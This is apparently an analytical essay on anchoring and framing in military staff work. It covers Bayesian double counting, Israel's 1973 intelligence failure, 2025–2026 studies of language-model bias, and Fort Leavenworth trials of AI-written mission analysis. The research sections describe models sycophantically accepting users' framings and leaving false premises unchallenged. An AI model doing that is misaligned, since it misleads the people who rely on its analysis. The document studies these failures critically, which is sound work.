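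Suppose a brigade is defending a valley, and the enemy will attack along either the northern or the southern road. Three independent reports arrive. Each is twice as likely if the enemy is coming from the south, so each halves the odds of a northern attack.

A staff that starts at even odds (1 to 1) of a northern attack ends at 1 to 8, or 11 percent, after the three reports. Another staff starts from a draft enemy estimate that puts the chance of a northern attack at 80 percent, or 4 to 1. The same reports bring it down to 4 to 8, or 33 percent. Both staffs now expect the attack in the south, but the second thinks a northern attack is three times as likely as the first does, so it has more reason to keep a reserve there.

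| Starting point | What the staff then counts | Final chance of a northern attack |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds | Three southern reports | 11% |
| Draft's 80% | Three southern reports | 33% |
| Draft's 80% | One southern report | 67% |
| Draft's 80% | The draft's own northern report again, then three southern reports | 67% |

The last row shows double counting. Suppose the draft moved from even odds to 80 percent because of one intercepted message that favored the north 4 to 1. The message is also in the staff's own file. An officer who starts from the draft's estimate and counts the message as new evidence quadruples the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The three reports favoring the south then lower the figure only to 67 percent. Checking the original message may make the officer feel especially careful. The staff can make the same mistake with any draft, whether written by a person or a language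 model, that gives a figure without listing the reports behind it.

The southern reports also need to be independent of each other. If three patrols are all repeating one villager's story, they count as one report, and the staff should stop at 67 percent.

The staff is right to start from the draft's figure if the evidence behind it justifies that figure and the staff does not count that evidence again. If the intercepted message really favors the north 4 to 1, the right answer is 33 percent, and the staff that started at even odds and left the message out was wrong. The enemy's record can also justify a figure, for instance if the enemy has used the northern road in four out of five comparable attacks. But if somebody copied the 80 percent from last month's slide and nobody can say where it came from, the staff should start again from what it knows. If it has no other reason to prefer either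 road, it should start at even odds, which leads to 11 percent.

The Army analysts' habits would add to the problem. If they start at 80 percent and receive all three southern reports, but treat two as neutral, they end at 67 percent. If they accept one report, treat another as neutral and interpret the last as a deception that favors the north 2 to 1, they return to 80 percent.

Tolcott's paper in Collyer describes BAUDI, an experimental Army aid that did such calculations for intelligence analysts. Analysts who used it came closer to the correct Bayesian results and distinguished better between likely and unlikely hypotheses. The aid should therefore help with poor weighting, but the user still had to supply the hypotheses and their starting probabilities, so a mistaken 80 percent would enter the calculation uncorrected.

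### Where the staff looks

The table's 67 percent figure rests on a single report because of the collection plan, which the enemy estimate largely determines. A staff that expects a northern attack sends most of its reconnaissance north, just as the Kell brigade's patrols would have watched the bridge, and so never receives two of the three southern reports. Everyone may then reason correctly, since 67 percent is the right figure for the evidence they have, but they cannot discover the missing reports by reading that evidence more carefully.

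Watching the expected route doesn't have to mislead a staff. Suppose good reconnaissance would spot preparations for a northern attack three times out of four, and the north would be quiet if the enemy were going south. Seeing nothing in the north is then four times as likely if the attack is coming from the south. A staff that counts this as evidence lowers its estimate of the chance of a northern attack from 67 percent to 33.

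Checking an enemy estimate against patrol reports works only when someone has decided beforehand what the patrols should see if the estimate is right, and notices when they don't see it. The check also fails if the enemy's activity is ambiguous enough for the staff to explain away, or if the sensors are switched off and the people relying on them don't know, both of which happened in Israel in 1973.

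### Israel's conditions for an Egyptian attack

On October 6, 1973, Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israel needed its reserves to meet an attack on that scale, and its director of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, had assured the army that it would have enough warning to call them up in an orderly way. The warning came at about 4:30 that morning, for an attack at 6 p.m., but the attack began at about 2 p.m.

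The Agranat Commission (1974), which the Israeli cabinet set up to investigate, blamed "obdurate adherence" to a belief known as "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. If both assumptions were right, Israel could judge the danger on both fronts largely by watching one Egyptian capability.

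The conception had real evidence behind it. According to *Israel's Wars, 1947–1993*, it came from documents that a close aide of Egypt's President Anwar Sadat had passed to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. (The book also claims that this aide later became a double agent, which other writers dispute.)

Events also seemed to support the conception. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a false alarm ten months before the war. Mossad's sources reported that Sadat had ordered the army to open fire at the end of December. Zeira told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal was "close to zero". In the following weeks Israel learned that Sadat had backed off, at least for the moment.

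Zeira was right that winter, but this should not have raised anyone's confidence much. Sadat would have held back in December 1972 if he would never attack without bombers, but also if he intended to attack and wasn't ready. Because his restraint fit both hypotheses about equally well, it should have left the odds between them about where they were.

At those meetings, Meir was sceptical of the official logic, saying, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, thought the Egyptian army would avoid a big campaign but that Sadat would make "a small war" in coordination with Syria. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan pointed out that Egypt's anti-aircraft weapons had improved, so Israel would lose planes and pilots in air attacks. Together, Zamir's and Dayan's remarks suggest a different estimate, in which Egypt fights for a limited goal near the canal and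 uses its missiles to keep the Israeli air force away. Under that plan, Egypt would not need to bomb Israel's airfields first.

### The warnings of October 1973

By early October the Egyptian and Syrian forces at the front were larger than ever before, and military intelligence had received many warnings. The Agranat Commission found that the research department explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. On October 5 the department became less sure, but its summary still rated the probability of war as low, and even "lower than low".

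Like the "neutral" ratings from Tolcott's analysts, the exercise explanation kept new evidence from changing Israel's early estimate. Troops, bridging equipment and artillery would move toward the canal before either an invasion or a large exercise. Once analysts had accepted the exercise explanation, they expected each new unit that appeared at the front. The commission pointed out that the unprecedented size of the deployment should have counted against this explanation.

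Reports that contradicted the estimate also did not always reach senior commanders. According to Israel National News, Zeira testified that about a week before the war military intelligence received a report of an Egyptian plan to cross the canal. The Chief of Staff never got it, because it seemed illogical. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning of a Syrian attack. Such filtering does more damage than a biased reading because commanders cannot reassess a report they have never seen.

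The commission noted that Zeira had held his post for only a year before the war, and that he had adopted and strengthened a conception that was already in place. His deputy for research, Brigadier General Arye Shalev, testified that he approached the conception flexibly and was willing to reconsider its validity from time to time. The commission compared this testimony with the department's documents and found that Shalev's evaluations had never left the conception's framework. A general willingness to reconsider does not pass the previous section's test for reframing, which requires a named trigger.

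The military's Intelligence Branch was the only organization in Israel that evaluated intelligence, so the Chief of Staff, the defense minister and the prime minister all received the same estimate, and no other body could correct it.

### The listening devices

Israel also had secret devices inside Egypt, the "special means of collection", which could pick up telephone and cable traffic and conversations in the rooms where the equipment stood. The Wilson Quarterly (2014), summarizing research by the Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph, reports that Meir and Dayan were certain these devices would alert them to any Arab move. But the devices were off. Egypt had obtained one a few months earlier, so officials had restricted the use of the rest, and only Zeira could decide to activate them.

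Menachem Digli, who ran the intelligence corps' collection department, testified that he pressed to have the devices activated throughout the week before the war and was refused, as quoted in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Zeira had reason to be cautious, since using the devices risked exposing them. But the estimate affected that calculation, because an officer who believes war is very unlikely will see little to gain from switching them on. The Agranat Commission also found, in general terms, that adherence to the conception had led Zeira not to use additional measures that might have revealed important information.

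The silence was worse for Meir and Dayan than an ordinary gap in intelligence because, unlike Zeira, they did not know the devices were off. Suppose they expected working devices to detect preparations for war three times out of four. Hearing nothing would then divide their odds on war by four, just as a quiet northern road should reassure a staff that is watching it. With the devices off, the silence carried no information.

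It is uncertain whether the devices would have given warning in time. Raz's *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* discusses that question and whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors into thinking the devices were working. If he did, this part of the failure was concealment rather than anchoring.

Historians also disagree about the failure as a whole. *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) offers a psychological explanation, in which leading intelligence officers had a strong need for a definite answer and stopped reconsidering once they had one. But according to *Sudden Attack*, a review from the Israeli security institute INSS, Bar-Joseph also argues in a later book that warning failures often stem from conscious actions by intelligence chiefs. Both explanations could be true of the same officer, but they call for different remedies, because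 a briefing on biases won't stop someone from withholding information.

### How much of the failure the estimate explains

The estimate was arguably reasonable, at least until the last few days. It rested on a very well-placed source and a real Egyptian weakness in the air, and it had held through the alarm of 1972. Egypt also kept its plans extraordinarily secret. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, that share of officers was still unaware two days before the attack. Zeira testified that 99 percent of Egyptian soldiers didn't know until the last minute that they were marching to a real war. An analyst listening to ordinary Egyptian units would mostly have heard people who believed they were on an exercise.

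This defense is much weaker for October 5. INSS (2025) counts 1973 among the surprise attacks in which defenders misinterpreted reliable warning. Deception made many signs look innocent, but it doesn't explain why the summary stayed at "lower than low" when the department was becoming less confident.

There is an even better argument that other failures mattered more. Even if analysts were right that war was unlikely, the risk could still be too high to leave two fronts without reserves. The Agranat Commission found that the Chief of Staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, should have recommended partial mobilization at the beginning of that week simply because of the forces facing Israel, and extensive mobilization by Friday morning even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. Even after Saturday's warning,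 armored units on the canal did not deploy in time under the plan the army did have, and Southern Command received no clear directive.

Mobilizing carried risks that no intelligence estimate could remove. Dayan testified that he told Elazar a call-up meant going to war, and that others might accuse Israel of aggression. The commission cleared Dayan and Meir of direct personal responsibility, and JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment* records the resulting complaint that the army had taken the blame for its political leaders. An account that concentrates on Zeira's conception is therefore convenient for several other people, which is a reason to treat it with a little care.

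Israel's Northern and Southern Commands were working under the same national estimate. According to the commission's final report, as covered in JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released; No Bombshells, Gonen's Shortcomings Highlighted*, Northern Command saw trouble coming, warned general headquarters and strengthened its forces, so the Syrian attack surprised it less than the Egyptian attack surprised the south. The fronts differed in many other ways, but a commander could evidently prepare for an attack that the intelligence branch thought unlikely.

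Still, the estimate and the lack of preparation were linked. The commission found that the army had no worked-out plan for a surprise attack on both fronts because it relied totally on the promise of warning. In December 1972 Elazar had accepted Zeira's low estimate but insisted on preparing anyway, saying that Sadat "can do illogical and stupid things". Preparing despite the same estimate would have been sound in October.

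## Experiments on how language models absorb a frame and pass it on

Israel's leaders in 1973 had no second estimate to compare with the first. A staff with a language model can get a second reading of its order within minutes, but that reading helps little if it only repeats the first. Its independence depends on whether the model adopts the frame in its prompt. The harm from an adopted frame then depends on whether the model's text changes what its readers think. Researchers tested both effects in 2025 and 2026, though on tasks very different from military planning.

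### Numbers in the prompt

The simplest experiments repeat Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune study on language models. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small open models with the original starting numbers, 10 and 65, but new questions, such as what share of UN members are Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated each model's average answer from the probabilities it gave to every answer from 0 to 100 percent. The average was usually higher with the higher starting number. The median shift across the six models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for the human subjects in the original study, though the human figure comes from a single question.

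The largest of these models, Llama-2-7B, is far weaker than the ones staffs use now. Results for stronger models depend heavily on what the model already knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a test of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. The test used an index on which 0 means the anchor made no difference and 1 means the answer essentially repeated the anchor. The median was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. People score about 0.49. Naming the experiment in the prompt didn't reduce the effect.

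Using the anchor may have been sensible when the quantity was invented, because the model had no other information. Confidence also seems to matter, not just knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while less confident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

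*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion properly as new facts arrive, and found a clear null result, with anchoring of 5 percent or less in GPT-5-mini and Gemma-4-31B. Anchoring on numbers is therefore not a fixed property of language models. But a division order contains many facts a model has never encountered, such as this week's enemy positions, so it resembles the invented quantities more than the general-knowledge questions.

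### What the attribution method measures

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer. The prompts have four parts: an opening scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number. The method removes parts of the prompt and checks how the probability of an answer changes. For each of the eight possible combinations of the other three parts, it compares the prompt with and without the anchor:

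contribution of the anchor to an answer = average over the eight combinations of [log-probability of the answer with the anchor − log-probability without it]

This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power. It is exact because four parts give only 16 possible prompts, and the method scores all of them. Valencia-Clavijo then averaged the contributions over all 101 possible answers and compared the results for 65 and 10.

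That last average makes the figure easy to misread. Suppose there were only three possible answers, 10, 40 and 70 percent. The low anchor adds 2 to the log-probability of "10" and nothing to the others, for an average of 0.67. The high anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of "70" and nothing to the others, for an average of 0.33. The high anchor raises the estimate, but its measured contribution is smaller. GPT-Neo-125M often showed this combination of higher estimates and lower attribution. The figure measures how much an anchor raises the log-probabilities of the listed answers on average, so finding which way it moves the estimate takes a separate calculation.

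Some of the 16 prompts are also fragments that nobody would type. With the other three parts removed, a prompt is little more than the number printed twice. Valencia-Clavijo also says that the method does not reveal the internal process that produces an answer. Applied to staff work, the method might show that one paragraph of an order made a particular answer more likely, but not whether the model had adopted the paragraph's frame or whether that frame was wrong.

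### Framing and false premises

Changing a prompt's wording can matter much more than adding a number. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a choice between A and B in an imaginary vote. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose it. One version of the prompt began with the individual's safety, and the other said that everyone survives if a majority chooses B. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second. The three Mistral models went from 0 to 100 percent, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25 to 35 percent.

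Each model answered each version 20 times at a setting that allows little random variation, so the 3,280 trials provide much less evidence than 3,280 independent trials would. The second version also leaves the reader to work out that A is always safe. Some models may have missed this, in which case part of the shift comes from faulty reasoning rather than a response to cooperative language. Whatever the cause, a staff would have received opposite recommendations on the same facts.

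*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models question the frame they receive. It used 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had human replies. In one, a person who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding wanted to become more fearless. The human reply defended fear as "a valuable friend", while GPT-4o offered strategies for overcoming it. Across eight models, 90 percent of answers accepted the asker's framing, compared with 60 percent of the human replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a similar human figure, 63 percent, from the same automated judge. People usually accept a questioner's frame too, often rightly, but the models did so more often.

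How often a model accepts a user's framing can also depend on how the user reaches the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, submitted 1,000 accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. ChatGPT accepted the writer's framing 29.9 percentage points more often through its consumer website than through the programming interface that researchers normally use. Gemini accepted it 4.5 points less often through its website. A safety test through one route may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a government portal that adds its own instructions.

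*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested requests that are closer to military staff work than personal quarrels are. The researchers took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests for each, ranging in strength from a neutral question to a demand for a document that supported the claim with evidence. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 percent when the request was strongest. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percent. The researchers also read 240 failures from two of the models and found that in 57 percent of them, the reasoning contained expressions of uncertainty but the answer still supported the false claim.

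This is probably the most useful of these results for a staff. An officer who tells a model to "write the problem statement for this order" is asking for a document that takes the order as given. The same officer might get more pushback by first asking neutrally whether the order fits the situation.

Planning assumptions raise a slightly different issue, because a staff wants the model to build on them. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to arithmetic problems. In one, Jones has 14 items to sell and the text gives no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it could not work out the total because it had no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered 42 without comment. The four models tested pointed out the missing information 8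 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable than when it was not.

Madiraju acknowledges that this can be a reasonable way to answer a hypothetical question, and nobody had told the models to reject such premises. But if an intelligence summary includes a passing claim that the enemy will leave a bridge standing, a model may base its plan on that claim without listing it as an assumption. A second model may not catch the omission. When Madiraju removed a required step from worked solutions and asked models whether the answer followed, the models accepted 78 to 99 percent of the solutions, although some of the missing steps were easy to infer.

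### Whether wording alone moves the reader

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's wording affects readers' decisions. They use "rhetorical misalignment" to mean that readers make worse decisions with that wording than a perfectly rational reader would make with the same information. They ran one experiment on people and another on simulated readers.

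In the first experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing examination. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then revise both. Over 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. But in an average of 2.81 percent of trials, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.6 percent for a small model based on Llama.

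One participant had correctly taken a patient's good hearing as a reason not to worry about earwax, then changed the answer because the analysis mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss. This looks like an effect of emphasis, but the analyses differed in content as well as wording, and some recommended the wrong answer, so the 2.81 percent can't be attributed to wording alone.

The researchers controlled the facts only in the second experiment, which had no human readers. They prepared a shared pool of neutrally worded claims for each question, so that the models' analyses would differ in language but not in information. DeepSeek-V3.1 then played two readers, one instructed to reason by Bayes' theorem and the other to show biases such as anchoring and overconfidence. The researchers measured how much worse the biased reader did.

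| Model that wrote the analysis | "Rational" reader correct | "Biased" reader correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.1% | 74.0% |

The gap was close to zero for the larger models and about six points for Llama-3.1-8B. The six-point gap is hard to interpret because the smaller model probably lost or garbled some facts as well as presenting them badly. If every analysis had conveyed the same information, the rational reader should have scored about the same on all of them, but its score fell from 93.6 to 80.1 percent. The biased reader was also following instructions to be biased, unlike real readers.

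The paper's data suggest that a model's analysis occasionally leads people to abandon a correct answer, and that wording had little effect on simulated readers when a strong model wrote the text. These findings are narrower than the paper's conclusion that language use alone can lead people to worse decisions.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) provides better evidence on how people respond to different wordings of the same facts. In the study, 1,648 people made choices in conversation with a chatbot. One problem gave the same distance to a restaurant either in miles or in minutes. Participants showed the familiar framing effect, and a mentally demanding conversation beforehand strengthened the biases in some of the tasks. The researchers scripted the choices themselves, so the experiment shows that people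 remain sensitive to wording when a chatbot presents it, but not that models tend to write misleadingly.

### Reading the summary first

A staff that asks for an AI draft at the start may read it before forming a view of its own. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading order on 278 people judging Amazon products. Participants first rated a product from its description. Half then read an AI summary followed by customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. All participants rated the product again after each source.

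The summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them (figures calculated from the study's statistical model). The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants moved further toward the reviews, so reading the reviews afterwards did correct a first impression. The summaries were more one-sided than real ones, because the researchers created opposite versions by reversing the claims in real summaries.

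Participants also often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5 percent. An officer who remembers ignoring a draft could similarly have been influenced by it.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found a smaller effect of position. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health issues, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but position made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Because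 the two kinds of summary select different facts, this experiment is closer to a test of frames than of wording alone.

Forming a judgement first doesn't fully protect against anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing advice from an AI system that was not a language model. They still moved toward the advice, whether it improved their answer or made it worse, and they moved further under time pressure, though they gave their first estimates slightly more weight than the advice.

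### From the order to the staff

These results suggest how a frame could spread through a headquarters and seem to gain support as it does. In the Sarn valley example, the model's draft kept the order's assumption that the district government was a partner. An officer could also write that assumption into the prompt by asking for "a problem statement for helping the district government restore security". If the staff then notices that the draft agrees with the order, the staff may become more confident in both.

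| Link | What researchers have tested | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Order to prompt | Nothing in these experiments | That officers carry the order's frame into their request |
| Prompt to draft | Models often accept a questioner's framing and leave false premises unchallenged | That they do the same with operation orders |
| Draft to reader | AI summaries and advice shift the judgements of shoppers, search users and medical experts | That a draft shifts a staff's view of its problem |
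| Agreement to confidence | Nothing in these experiments | That a staff counts the match between draft and order as confirmation |

No experiment has followed a frame through all four links. None of these researchers has measured whether a model's restatement is more convincing than the original order, although Sathyanathan and colleagues noticed that reasoning models sounded more confident and persuasive about both true and false claims. A model may also change the frame, so a draft could contain one that nobody at division intended. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines the framing changes that models introduce when they summarize a text.

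Staff can become overconfident in a premise if they overestimate how often the model would challenge a false one. Suppose the staff sees a 50 percent chance that the government is a reliable partner, and the model would leave this premise unchallenged 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false, which is within the range that Sathyanathan and colleagues found for their strongest requests. The model's agreement should then raise the staff's confidence from 50 to 60 percent. An officer who treats the model as an independent analyst who would leave a false premise unchallenged only 10 percent of the time will become 90 percent confident.

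If the model's only information about the valley is the order, its agreement should not raise anyone's confidence. Its agreement is informative only if the staff also gives it evidence that could count against the order, such as reports of police extortion, and asks it to look for a conflict.

Military tests of how AI output affects people have barely begun. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a pilot study with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts, who have so far worked only without AI, to provide a baseline.

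## Two Fort Leavenworth trials of model-written mission analysis

The Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, trains Army majors for staff work. In 2026, instructors and students there published accounts of two trials whose tasks were much closer to mission analysis than shopping or medical questions are. In one, AI agents wrote almost an entire mission analysis. In the other, a model maintained the enemy estimate for a group that had no intelligence officer. Neither trial was designed to test anchoring, but both show where a wrong frame could enter the analysis and who could notice it.

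### Fourteen students against two students and four agents

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a contest between two teams working on the same scenario. Fourteen students did the mission analysis with minimal help from AI, using Army doctrine, the scenario's order and annexes, and their commander's guidance. A team of two students used AI agents to produce a parallel briefing. An agent here is a language model with standing instructions, a set of documents and one task.

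The pair built the agents on Palantir Vantage, which converts documents into a structured form that a model can search without reading everything at once. Earlier wargaming experiments had used similar techniques, and *Accelerating Decision-Making (2026)* describes applications of language models to wargaming at the same college. The pair first considered one agent for each warfighting function, the Army's term for fields such as intelligence, fires and logistics. They settled on three agents and later added a fourth to make the slides.

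| Agent | What it received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | All scenario documents, doctrine, the commander's guidance | Running estimates, assets and shortfalls, tasks, constraints, facts and assumptions, risks |
| IPOE | The base order, its intelligence annex, doctrine | Enemy estimate, terrain analysis, high-value targets, intelligence gaps, collection plan |
| Combined | The output of the Overall and IPOE agents | Timeline, problem statement, mission statement, proposed evaluation criteria |
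| MA Brief | The other agents' products, without the original scenario | Briefing slides |

The agents ran on "GPT-4.1 equivalents", which were well behind the best models by the time the article appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the agents' instructions. Weist and Kepley say this was to avoid bias, presumably because students writing the instructions might have included the answer they expected.

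That seems a sensible precaution, but it also meant that one model determined what all four agents should look for. The finished briefing lacked risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced the omission to the instructions. Officers can fairly easily spot a missing risk assessment because they know the briefing should have one, but they have no similar checklist for spotting a wrong assumption.

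### What the times and scores measure

Weist and Kepley report that the human staff needed about five hours and the AI team two. Their itemized times for the human staff total 5.5 hours, with 4.5 for analysis and half an hour each for slides and rehearsals. They list no rehearsal time for the AI team, so leaving rehearsals out gives a fair comparison of five hours against two. The gap in person-hours is much larger, at 70 for the human staff and four for the AI team.

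The AI team spent one hour setting up the agents and one hour generating the products. A staff that reused the agents could save much of the first hour. Weist and Kepley call human validation essential, but their breakdown of the two hours doesn't list it. An officer who reads the order and annexes closely enough to check the draft will use up some of the three hours saved.

Working through the scenario for five hours also gave all fourteen students knowledge of it that doesn't appear in their briefing. In a real headquarters, the same people would develop the courses of action next. If they started from the agents' briefing instead, most of what they knew about the problem would come from that briefing.

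The trial scored quality as "equivalence" to the human staff's products, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. The AI briefing got 60 percent overall and 90 percent without the slides that relied heavily on graphics. The intelligence preparation section got 30 percent with its graphics counted. Weist and Kepley don't say who gave these scores or what the scorers compared, so the scores are better treated as rough judgements than as measurements. If the overall score is a weighted average, the graphics-heavy slides must have carried at least a third of the weight, because otherwise even a zero on those slides would have left the average above 60 percent.

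Intelligence preparation scored low because the IPOE agent could not draw the terrain or the enemy's expected positions, although it described both accurately in words, according to Weist and Kepley. Newer models can produce graphics, so this gap may not last. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) identified a deeper weakness, a lack of geospatial reasoning, in Donovan, another generative AI system for military users. A model with that weakness might draw a neat overlay and still misjudge what the terrain allows.

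The lack of maps also affects framing. A map of the Kell sector shows the ferry site whether or not anyone thinks it is important, but a written description leaves it out unless the writer or the model has already treated it as relevant.

The agents did better on text, and Weist and Kepley judged their problem and mission statements clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine than the students' versions, which were sometimes wordy. This judgment is in tension with the scoring, because a statement that improves on the human one is no longer an exact match. Concise statements may also leave out useful information, since some of the extra words in a staff's draft, though not all, record a disagreement that the staff hasn't settled.

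### One wrong assumption, four agents

Weist and Kepley report no case of a false assumption passing from one agent to the next, so this example is invented. Suppose the staff at Kell builds the same four agents. The engineer annex to the division's order contains the line "Arden ferry site closed to civilian traffic from 1 May." The Overall agent drops "to civilian traffic", as a tired captain easily could, and writes the planning assumption "The Arden ferry site is closed and will not be available."

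The running estimates follow from the assumption that nobody can use the ferry site, so the engineer section's estimate sets aside no equipment for it.

The Combined agent receives the assumption and the estimates, and writes this problem statement: "2nd Brigade must seize the only crossing in its sector before the enemy reserve arrives." The word "only" now implies the assumption without identifying it as one. Staffs are much less likely to test an adjective in the problem statement than an entry on the list of assumptions.

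The agent that wrote the problem statement also proposes the evaluation criteria, which are time to reach the bridge and combat power left to hold it. As Barton recommended, the two have the same author and are consistent, so both now put the ferry site at a disadvantage.

The MA Brief agent then makes the slides. It may keep the ferry assumption on a long list or drop it to save space. It cannot discover the mistake, because it has neither the order nor the engineer annex. It can only look for contradictions among the products, and there are none. The commander sees an assumption, an engineer estimate, a problem statement and a set of criteria that support one another, although all depend on one misread line.

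The mistake might surface at one point in the chain. The IPOE agent works separately, using the base order and the intelligence annex, so it might list the ferry site as a possible crossing. The Combined agent would then have two products that disagree. It could report the conflict, which would be very useful. But its job is to synthesize, so it could also follow the explicit assumption without mentioning the conflict.

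Human staffs also lose information when they summarize. But when the executive officer of a fourteen-person staff writes "the only crossing" on the whiteboard, the engineer who read the annex is probably in the room and can object. In the two-student team, no one can object unless one of the students has read the same line of the annex.

How much this matters depends on how many readers can check the source. Suppose each reader who compares the assumption with the annex has an even chance of noticing the mistake. If the two later agents and both students make the comparison independently, the mistake goes unnoticed one time in sixteen. If only one student does, it goes unnoticed half the time. Giving the later agents the annex would help less than it does in this calculation, because agents that run on the same model may misread the same line in the same way.

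A precaution that takes less work is to keep the source sentence with every assumption, including on the slide. A commander who reads "Ferry site unavailable (engineer annex: closed to civilian traffic from 1 May)" can spot the mistake without opening the annex. This helps catch misreadings of the order, but not assumptions that are wrong in the order itself.

### Why a match with the human staff proves little about the frame

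If the human staff at Kell had also reduced "a crossing" to "the bridge", agents that did the same would score close to 100 percent on the problem statement. Agents that wrote that the division needs more than one place to cross would lose points on the problem statement, the restated mission and the criteria, even if they had interpreted the order better.

Equivalence is a reasonable measure of whether a model can stand in for this staff, but it takes the staff's framing of the problem as the standard. At Leavenworth, both teams also worked from the same order and commander's guidance, so they could have agreed and both been wrong.

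The scores also lack a baseline, because the trial had only one human staff. The agents' 60 percent would be impressive if two groups of fourteen students matched each other at only 65 percent, but not if they matched at 95 percent. Scoring a second human group against the first would have provided that baseline.

The U.S. Air Force avoided this difficulty in the Nellis trial by scoring plans on viability instead of likeness to a human product. A school could go further, because its instructors control the scenario. To test the framing directly, they could plant a conflict between the assigned mission and the intelligence annex, then record which teams raise it with the commander.

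The trial could not have detected anchoring even with perfect scoring, because it did not compare anyone's view of the problem with and without a draft. The fourteen students made their judgements without the agents' draft, and the two-student team's result was what the agents produced.

The college already divides its students into staff groups (Kepley was in 17C), so it probably has enough people to give some groups different drafts of the same order and other groups no draft.

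### The hidden-assumptions claim and the reply to critics

Weist and Kepley also say that the AI's impartiality "surfaced hidden assumptions" and challenged human biases. If so, a model's draft could anchor a staff to one framing of the problem, but it could also lead the staff to question its framing.

They give no example, and they don't say whose assumptions these were or whether anyone changed a product as a result. A modest version of the claim is easy to believe, since an agent told to list assumptions will list many, and some will probably be missing from the human list. "Impartiality" is a stretch, though. A model has no career to protect or earlier plan to defend, but the experiments on false premises show that it often accepts the assumptions built into a request. Both teams at Leavenworth produced lists of assumptions, so someone could have counted how many valid ones each team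 found that the other missed.

Weist and Kepley discuss three objections from critics: staffs may accept polished drafts without checking them, junior officers may lose the skill of doing the analysis themselves, and a draft's orderly structure may hide unresolved priorities or trade-offs that a human staff would have brought out by arguing. The third objection is closest to the concern about frames.

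They accept that the objections are legitimate in principle but argue that human validation, training in how to assign tasks to an AI, and the commander's oversight "directly mitigate these risks". They add that a staff that no longer has to do routine synthesis can put more effort into creative problem framing, and that officers should be as skeptical of a model's output as of any staff recommendation.

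This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because the trial did not measure whether validation catches a bad frame. The trial also weakens the point about creative framing. The Combined agent wrote the problem statement, so the students handed over the work that the time savings were supposed to make room for. A two-person team also has far fewer people to do the arguing. The saved hours could go into a second round of analysis, as Weist and Kepley suggest, but a commander would have to insist on it.

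### An enemy estimate without an intelligence officer

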